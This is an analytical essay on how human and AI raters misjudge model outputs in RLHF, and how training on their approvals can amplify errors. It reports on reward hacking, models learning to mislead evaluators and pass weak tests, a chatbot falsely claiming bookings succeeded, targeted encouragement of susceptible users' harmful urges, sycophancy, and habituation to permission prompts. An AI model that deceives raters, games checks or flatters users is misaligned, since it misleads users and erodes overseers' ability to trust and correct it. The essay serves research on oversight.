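The most striking claim in the paper is that removing highly inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts the average rating by 13.2 points. If so, ordinary averaging would hide a large error. But the analysis behind this claim does not use repeated or reworded prompts. It groups the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates a ratio for each rater and theme:

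inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected if the rater's scores were grouped at random

A rater who consistently scores prompts by severity can have a ratio near 1, which is supposed to mean that they have no structured view of the theme. Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at eleven levels of harm, from benign to plainly harmful, so one theme can contain both mild and severe requests. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about weapons 90 and every prompt about privacy 30. Their scores don't vary within a theme, so their ratio is 0. Another rater ignores the theme and gives mild requests 20 and severe ones 80. If both themes contain the same mix, this rater's ratio is about 1. By this measure, the second rater is inconsistent, even if they would give exactly the same scores a month later.

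The two headline numbers also need correcting. The 13.2 points are the difference between raters with below-median ratios, who found the prompts more harmful, and those with above-median ratios. Removing the above-median raters would raise the overall average by only about half that, 6.6 points. For the majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. Using only the low-ratio raters changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the high-ratio raters changed it for 11. The published 18.6% roughly matches the combined total of 28 prompts, but a developer would apply only one of the two filters.

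Some changes in verdict are unsurprising, because 64% of the prompts came from the middle three of the eleven harm levels. A slightly stricter group of raters can push many borderline prompts over the threshold. A fair comparison would remove a random half of the raters and count how many verdicts change.

The filter selects stricter people, since a higher ratio went with lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). It doesn't appear to select a particular demographic group, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Li, Mire and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower harm scores, but all the traits together explained only about 2% of the variance. A filter can therefore remove a point of view without removing any recognisable group.

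PluriHarms has no independent measure of how harmful a prompt is, so its data don't show that the stricter raters are more often right. To test for error, researchers could show people the same prompts again later, remove anyone who changed their ratings, and see whether the remaining ratings agree better with the judgment of experts on each kind of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

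### When an unstable choice is still informative

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested whether raters' preferences are stable. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. If people have real preferences about any answers, they should have them about these. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance. The researchers then used only the "much better" judgments to train and test their model.

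A rater with a repeat rate of 68% could have a preference in every comparison or in only some of them. Suppose, ignoring ties, that one rater has a mild preference in every comparison and picks the answer they like better 80% of the time. They will repeat a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Another rater has a fixed preference in 36% of comparisons and chooses at random in the rest. They will repeat a choice with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, which is also 68%.

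Each label from the wavering rater carries some information, while 64% of the coin-tosser's labels carry none. Asking each question a third time would not distinguish the two raters, because both would give the same answer all three times in 52% of cases. A difference would first appear in the fourth round, when the wavering rater would have given the same answer every time in 41% of cases and the coin-tosser in 44%.

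Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on weak preferences. Pooling several people's choices makes these preferences more reliable. If five people, like the wavering rater, each independently choose an answer 80% of the time, their majority will favour it 94% of the time. Pooling doesn't help when people choose at random. It makes matters worse when their choices depend on the order of the answers or the wording of the question, because the pooled result then looks like firm evidence for a preference nobody has.

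Large samples can give very stable results. *LLMAdBench* (2026) repeatedly split ratings of adverts in chatbot answers into random halves, and the preferences estimated from the two halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. This is good evidence against pure noise, but not against a mistake that most raters share, because such a mistake would appear in both halves.

Forcing people to choose a winner adds to the noise in preference labels. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. In 63% of disagreements between two people, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* called 148 of 821 pairs "about the same". An interface without that option would have recorded a preference for each of those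 pairs.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, preference labels are sound when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. Comparisons often meet these conditions when one answer is clearly better, but often don't when they involve political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Experts who compared long research reports written by AI agreed with one another 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more on law and technology than on the arts and daily life.

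Checking whether raters' preferences are stable is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating job would add $250. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) included two such checks. It showed raters some pairs again in reversed order, and it gave them pairs of identical answers to test whether they noticed.

### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

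Another way to test a preference is to ask the rater to explain it. Psychologists have found that people often explain choices they never made. In the original experiment, participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. They objected in only 13% of cases. The researchers called this failure to notice a reversed choice "choice blindness."

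Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to preference labelling. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset by Anthropic and picked the better answer. After four of the choices, the next page showed the rejected answer under a heading that called it their selection, and asked them to justify it. The page didn't show the other answer or say whether the one shown had been A or B. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases and missed or ignored it in the other 182 (91%). Thirty-nine of the 50 never objected.

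In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other answer, which said that Lucifer itself was a planet, and they praised it as "specific and accurate". But most people did not clearly argue for the swapped answer. Wu compared each justification with both answers:

| What the justification contained | Cases, of 200 | Share |
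|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| General praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

The second row suggests that many people remembered what they had liked about the original answer. Nine participants who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so they may have noticed it and kept quiet.

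Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested that possibility with 64 people who chose between photographs on a computer. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps in one experiment and 60% in the other. When the researchers then told them about the swaps and asked them to find the swapped pairs on a sheet, participants identified 135 of the 206 they had not reported (65.5%). Their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures, a sign of surprise, even when they said nothing. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, while others took the swap to be part of the experiment.

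How far this applies to text is uncertain. Participants later identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported when the pictures were colour photographs, but only 29% when they were black-and-white faces, and some may have worked out the swaps afterwards rather than noticing them at the time. Still, people in Wu's experiment failed to object 91% of the time, and they probably failed to notice less often than that.

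Wu argues that it doesn't matter for training whether a rater misses a swap or notices it and says nothing, because the corrupted label is the same. But ordinary rating software doesn't swap people's choices. The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because participants in the experiment had already chosen when the swap took place, and an RLHF developer would have recorded that choice correctly.

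Missing a swap also does not prove that the original choice was uninformed. Someone can read two unfamiliar answers carefully, choose one for a good reason, and then forget which one they picked. But forgetting may not fully explain missed swaps. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), people in a study of eyewitness identification who had remembered a face correctly were no more likely than others to notice a swap immediately. Indifference is another possible explanation. Grassi and colleagues found that people objected less often when they had been unsure of their choice, and one participant who had said nothing about a swap described the decision as "50:50".

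The experiment does show that a written justification is weak evidence that a rater had a reason for their choice. Developers sometimes ask raters to explain their choices as a check on quality. But a rater who can see the chosen answer can produce a plausible explanation from it, even if they had no reason when they chose it. To find out whether a rater understood the comparison, a developer would have to hide both answers and ask what was wrong with the rejected one.

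### AI judges and misattributed choices

Developers could replace human raters with AI models, so Wu gave fifteen models a similar test. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4–33% of the time.

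The models could detect the error by checking their own explanations, which remained in the conversation. When Wu had them give only a letter, acceptance of false statements about their choices rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected nearly every false statement. Wu concludes that detection relies on matching text rather than on real self-monitoring. This matters less to a developer than it might seem, because checking the record is a good way to find out what one chose.

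Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid data, the median model switched in 91.4% of cases. So a model that reliably remembers its choice may still abandon it as soon as someone disagrees. The exact rates are out of date because the models Wu tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

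Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label in the dataset. This is a doubtful measure, since a model can be certain and still disagree with a human rater.

### How reversed labels change a reward model

Wu's last experiment asks what happens to a reward model when some preference labels are the wrong way round. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts part of the answer. If A's true score is 2 points higher than B's, 88% of labels should favour A. Now suppose that a share ε of all labels is reversed at random. The probability that a label favours A, which was σ(r_A − r_B), becomes:

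P(label favours A) = (1 − ε) · σ(r_A − r_B) + ε · σ(r_B − r_A)

With ε = 16.3%, this is 0.837 × 0.881 + 0.163 × 0.119, or about 75.7%. A reward model trained on these labels without correcting for ε will learn the score gap that produces 75.7% agreement, which is ln(0.757 / 0.243), or about 1.13.

| Labels reversed | Labels favouring A | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.1% | 2.00 |
| 16.3% | 75.7% | 1.13 |
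| 32.6% | 63.3% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |

If raters prefer answer A to answer B, reversing some of their labels shrinks the gap between the two answers' scores, but A stays ahead until half the labels are reversed. Developers commonly test a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the chosen answer in a pair the higher score. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay almost the same while the gap shrinks.

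Wu found this pattern in practice by training two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset with 0–50% of the labels reversed. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers fell by half when about 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Yet the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

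A smaller gap is not necessarily harmful. If every gap shrank by half, a developer could double the scores. The change in how the models ranked answers is better evidence of damage. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's ranking flipped on about 11% of the test pairs. Its accuracy hardly moved because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these flips would probably occur between any two training runs.

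The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs where the model's scores were closest, the signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Wu considers errors on close calls realistic, because people are least reliable there. But a rater who guesses on close calls gets only about half of them wrong, while Wu reversed all of them. The experiment therefore shows the effect of systematic error on close calls, which is worse than the effect of indecision.

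To see whether the damage reached a model's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen answers. Picking with the original reward model improved the score by 0.335, while picking with one trained on 50% reversed labels did not improve it. Yet the corrupted reward model gave its own picks higher scores the more answers it had to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have believed that the answers were getting better. It also tended to score longer answers higher, although its training labels contained no information.

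It is unclear how many labels in real datasets record preferences the raters don't hold. The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for some inconsistency, and treats an 80% preference as a score gap of 1.4. Wu's reversals are in addition to this inconsistency. Anthropic's researchers agreed with this dataset's raters only about 63% of the time, and Wu's participants agreed with the labels 56% of the time. Such disagreement can come from careless errors, different tastes, or pairs in which neither answer is better.

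### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters' random errors partly cancel out, but errors that most raters make in the same direction do not. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that confident wording causes such shared errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Some crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, others scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third group rated how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

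Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary answers, partly because they were shorter and claimed less, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality score (0.68). That correlation could mean that people like confident answers or that good answers sound confident, but changing the tone through hidden instructions did affect how many errors people found.

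Inattention doesn't explain this. As a check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer to a completely different question, and raters marked it down more than 97% of the time. Raters also marked these answers as less factually accurate, despite instructions to judge accuracy independently of the question. A bad overall impression seems to have influenced how they judged the facts. Refusing to answer affected the overall quality scores much more than a factual error, which takes more work to find.

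Style is harder to separate from substance in votes from real users. Compar:IA is a French government-backed website where people compare anonymous chatbot answers. Its organisers warn in *compar:IA* (2026) that longer or more confident answers may win without being better, and that some users may not read both. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 votes from the site, notes that an earlier attempt to correct another site's rankings for length and formatting could not settle whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. A user can reasonably prefer a well-organised answer because it may be easier to understand. Citations raise a similar difficulty. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people favour answers that cite more diverse sources, and that AI judges favour them more strongly, even though these judges could not look the sources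 up.

More recent experiments found that cautious wording helps people reject an AI's errors only when it coincides with them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people working with an AI partner accepted 59% of its wrong contributions. When the experimenters added hedging to exactly those contributions, acceptance fell to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, they had no significant effect on acceptance of wrong or correct contributions.

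In ordinary use, human approval of AI output mostly doesn't reflect understanding. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so confidence is a real but weak clue that an answer is right. A rater who prefers confident answers will still approve most of the errors, and a model trained on that rater's labels may learn to sound sure whether or not it is right.

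## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

Raters who don't fully understand an answer will approve some errors. If developers train a model on those approvals, the reward model learns to reward the errors raters miss, and training makes those errors more common. Raters then see fewer of the errors they can catch, so their later approvals are weaker evidence that an answer is right.

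### How approved errors multiply

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 30% contain obvious errors and 20% contain convincing errors. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers, 10% of those with obvious errors and 80% of those with convincing errors. Suppose also that one round of training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often raters approve it.

| | Before training | After one round |
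|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 70% |
| Obvious errors | 30% | 5% |
| Convincing errors | 20% | 25% |
| Share of all answers that raters approve | 64% | 84% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approve | 38% | 69% |

Training has improved the model because raters mostly prefer correct answers. The raters judge exactly as they did before, but they now approve 69% of its wrong answers. Their sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well they distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, has halved from about 1.6 to 0.8 because the model no longer makes most of the errors they could catch.

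The result is worse on questions the model cannot answer. All its answers to these questions are wrong, so training can only replace obvious errors with convincing ones. With the same raters, approval of these answers also rises from 38% to 69%.

A rise in approvals of wrong answers doesn't prove that training made a model worse. A study also has to measure whether the model's answers became more accurate.

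### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks with known answers, then paid people to judge the models' output from before and after training.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

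The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithm problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

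The reading task had 35 evaluators, all native English speakers hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The programming task had 10, all students with Python experience. The researchers had dismissed applicants who were careless or who simply agreed with the model. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

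| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. Evaluators' rate of approving wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the paper's summary writes as percentages. The relative increase was about 60% on both tasks. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each setting.

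Evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both the original and trained models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

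The outputs suggest how training produced this effect. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model defended one answer throughout. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

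Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The evaluator rejected the better program because its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

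### Whether the experiment resembles ordinary RLHF

The time limit made the reading task very hard. A passage of 5,000 tokens has perhaps 3,800 words, so someone who reads 250 words a minute would finish about a fifth of it in three minutes. Even before training, evaluators were wrong 41–43% of the time on two-option questions, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Wen and colleagues took the limit from earlier studies and note that users who rate chatbots online may spend only about a minute. But they did not vary the limit, so the experiment can't show how much better evaluators would have done with more time.

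A more serious criticism is about how the models were trained. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage. They were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. The code also cut so much of the passage given to the model in training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. As in the invented example, a model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by making wrong answers more convincing.

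According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation and that the judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues responded that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never mentions the missing text. The reply is reasonable for the reward model, because real raters often lack the time or means to check. It is less convincing for the model itself, since a developer has little reason to hide most of a text from a model that must answer questions about it.

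Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model, showed it and the reward model the full passage, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They conclude that the missing text fully explains the original result, but another of their runs contradicts this. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions must have mattered too.

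They also did not repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time may still make errors that are harder to catch than before, as in the invented example. They did not rerun the programming experiment either, but they found that its code had cut about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

The programming result has a different weakness, because the reward came from two automatic tests rather than from people. Wen and colleagues defend this choice by noting that the two-test reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49). The experiment is good evidence that a flawed reward can unintentionally produce a model that misleads people, but weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF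 does so.

### When the rater is the user

Users who rate answers with a thumbs up or down have more reason to reward agreement than paid raters do, because they are judging answers to their own questions, often about their own plans or beliefs. Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using training based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update, which also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was, reached all users on 25 April. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

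OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

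Approval also failed as a way to test the update. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic, and that the version won the user tests because people came back to it more often.

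This episode doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no comparison of the model with and without that data.

Meta has tested user reactions more directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will respond to a message with a "Love" emoji. Training on this prediction produced 28% more Love reactions in live tests, but it also led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving as its developers intended. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's later work on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. When the developers used predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward, the characters became wordy and ended conversations with flattery.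 The developers kept the prediction only for choosing training examples.

Experiments help explain why users reward sycophancy with their clicks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives, people rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic model more. Yet these answers made them less inclined to act for the good of others. Participants may have understood every sentence they approved, but they lacked the other person's side of the conflict, which an agreeable answer gave them no reason to consider.

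*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, most commonly because the model validated something the user already believed. In some of these, it affirmed the user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy over dozens of exchanges. Conversations with the potential for such distortions received thumbs-ups at above-average rates. Training on these ratings would therefore reward such conversations, although the correlation covers only users who chose to rate and doesn't show that such training caused the behaviour.

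### Models that learn whom to mislead

A model can also learn something during a conversation about the person who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only a few users reward harmful answers. They used other language models to play the users and repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on the resulting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

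In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as wanting to take drugs. Users whose descriptions suggested gullibility or dependence gave positive ratings if the chatbot encouraged the urges, while independent users did not. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their urges and give everyone else appropriate advice. Other differences between the descriptions had the same effect, so the model didn't need to be told that a user was gullible.

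An overall approval rate would not reveal this behaviour, and reading a sample of conversations might miss it too. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from a susceptible user. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either, because the model scored about the same as before training. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training examples in some runs. The model's test scores improved, but its behaviour towards susceptible users changed little.

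In another setting, the chatbot took an action that users couldn't see. It tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users gave it poor ratings if it admitted the error. It learned through training to claim that the booking had succeeded. The theory of partial observability predicts this kind of deception.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose what the susceptible ones would reward. The experiments therefore show that training can find and exploit a small group who reward such answers, but not how many real people would. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them and must rely on whatever persuades raters in general. Raters lose that protection when they chat with the model themselves, as they do in some of Meta's annotation work.

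### How a small bias towards agreement grows

Paid raters can still favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a bias makes a model more sycophantic. They start from a standard idealisation of RLHF:

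new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose a user's question contains a false belief, which the model endorses 20% of the time before training. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4 points, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. With β = 1, the model agrees 27% of the time. With β = 5, it agrees 65% of the time, slightly more often than raters choose agreement. With β = 10, it agrees 94% of the time.

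The result also depends on how often the model endorsed the false belief before training. If it had done so only 1% of the time, the same raters and β = 5 would bring it to about 7%. A model that is sure of its facts is therefore less likely to become sycophantic.

When training pressure is weak, whether the model becomes more or less likely to agree depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one, not just on how often they prefer agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, perhaps because that answer is dangerous. The average is then slightly negative, and training makes the model a little less likely to agree. A few decisive rejections by people who understand the problem can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Under strong pressure, the average isn't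 a reliable guide, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate the result.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The reward models favoured correction on the rest, so they had learned a good deal about accuracy. But the researchers had instructed a model to agree or to correct, and its answers may differ from those a model gives without such instructions.

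Like Wu, they then used best-of-N, a method in which a reward model picks the best of several answers. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. The method nearly guarantees this result, but it matters for Meta's decision to use predicted thumbs-ups only for choosing training examples, because choosing those with the highest predicted approval applies the same kind of pressure as a direct reward, though perhaps less strongly.

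Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, as with thumbs ratings. If they are right, developers could reduce the bias by having someone else judge the answers, ideally someone who knows the subject.

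They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.4 points, the same amount that the raters' bias added. To apply it, a developer needs an automatic way to detect that a belief is false and that the answer agrees with it. A model under strong training pressure may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, for example by what it leaves out.

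### Rewards that do not come from clicks

Outsiders can't determine how much current training depends on human clicks. In May 2025, OpenAI said the factors in its reward signals included correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written specification and whether users like an answer, but it did not give their weights. For the social chatbots that Nie and colleagues worked on until September 2025, the main reward came from comparisons by trained raters, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. There is no automatic check for that quality.

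Where a complete check of correctness exists, training on it removes much of the problem. Wen and colleagues also trained their models on true correctness instead of a flawed reward. The models became more accurate, and false approvals increased much less than with the flawed reward. On the programming task, evaluators also became better at judging when to be confident. On the reading task, they often found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". The reward did not encourage good explanations, so a model could become more accurate without becoming easier to understand.

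A model can exploit an incomplete check just as it can exploit a hurried rater. In Wen's programming experiment, the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests without solving the problem. Adding tests would catch more of these programs, but someone has to know which tests are missing.

Developers can also write down what a good answer requires and have an AI judge apply those criteria. Such a judge doesn't get tired, and people can examine the criteria without a time limit. Shapira and colleagues regard their results as support for these methods, because the methods need not inherit raters' biases. But a judge trained on human preferences may well inherit them, as the public reward models in their own experiment did. Wu's experiments found that AI judges also often change their judgments when someone disagrees with them. And according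 to *Who's in Charge?*, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage the harmful patterns in the paper's conversations.

Williams and colleagues tried AI judges as a safeguard. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it considered harmful, in one version by applying a written set of principles. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The judge removed the false claims but did not recognise the new tactic as harmful, so training reinforced it, just as training on human ratings had reinforced behaviour that the raters misjudged.

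Clicks can also shape a model that was never trained on them. A company that builds several versions and releases the one users like best is applying a form of best-of-N to whole models, which favours any version that wins approval by flattery. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. The blocking rule helps only if the people raising concerns can recognise the problem and the company gives their judgment more weight than it did in April 2025.

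## Permission prompts and the habit of saying yes

A permission prompt gives a person the chance to stop an AI agent's mistake before it happens. But a coding agent may show dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, most of them for harmless actions. People pay less attention after many similar requests, an effect called approval fatigue. Security researchers documented a similar decline in people's responses to computer warnings long before coding agents existed.

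### How people stop noticing warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with an older theory, in which someone who sees a warning forms a mental model of it and unconsciously compares later warnings with that model. When a new warning looks the same, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the warning. What they decided about the first few warnings then carries over to the rest.

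To observe this directly, the researchers had 15 people lie in a brain scanner on five consecutive days and rate the severity of security warnings. Each warning appeared four times a day. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas weakened with repetition, and people's eyes settled on fewer points, down from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Another imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a sharp drop in visual activity after only the second exposure.

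People who look less at a warning may still decide correctly, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions ruled out any app that requested permission to charge the user's credit card, delete photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before starting, and the instructions warned that they might lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps.

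The students saw fewer than five permission screens a day, yet the share of forbidden apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64%. It fell to 55% among students whose screens always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose screens kept changing in appearance. The researchers had assigned students to the two groups at random and given both the same incentives. Boredom with the task might explain why both groups got worse, but the 21-point gap between them suggests that attention also played a part.

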